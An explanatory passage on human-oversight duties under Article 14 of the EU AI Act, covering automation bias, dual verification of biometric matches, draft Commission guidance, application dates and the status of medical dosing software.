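Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as consolidated in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build in oversight measures or specify measures for the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

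The article doesn't require a read-back or set a minimum catch rate. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers have the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, and they call the division of responsibility between providers and the organisations using their systems asymmetric. Awareness alone is also not enough. Dong and colleagues warned their experts that the AI could be wrong, and the experts still missed 56% of the planted errors.

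The closest thing to a required procedure is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. "Separately" seems to mean that each person checks the match independently, rather than one agreeing with the other while looking at the same screen.

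According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 make clear that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, so a provider can't avoid these rules by adding a person to the process. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission promises further guidelines on how to meet the requirements. Until it publishes them, companies have to decide for themselves what evidence would show that oversight is effective. A log of completed read-backs would be weak evidence, and the catch rate and false-alarm rate from tests with planted errors would be much stronger.

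None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), starts them on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

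A program that recommends gentamicin doses would probably count as a medical device and fall under the 2028 date, but a proposed reform could change that. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that, under the reform, the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, although the Commission could later restore some of them. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is due to vote on simplifying the device rules in December 2026, so companies that sell dosing software don't yet know whether they will have to comply with Article 14.
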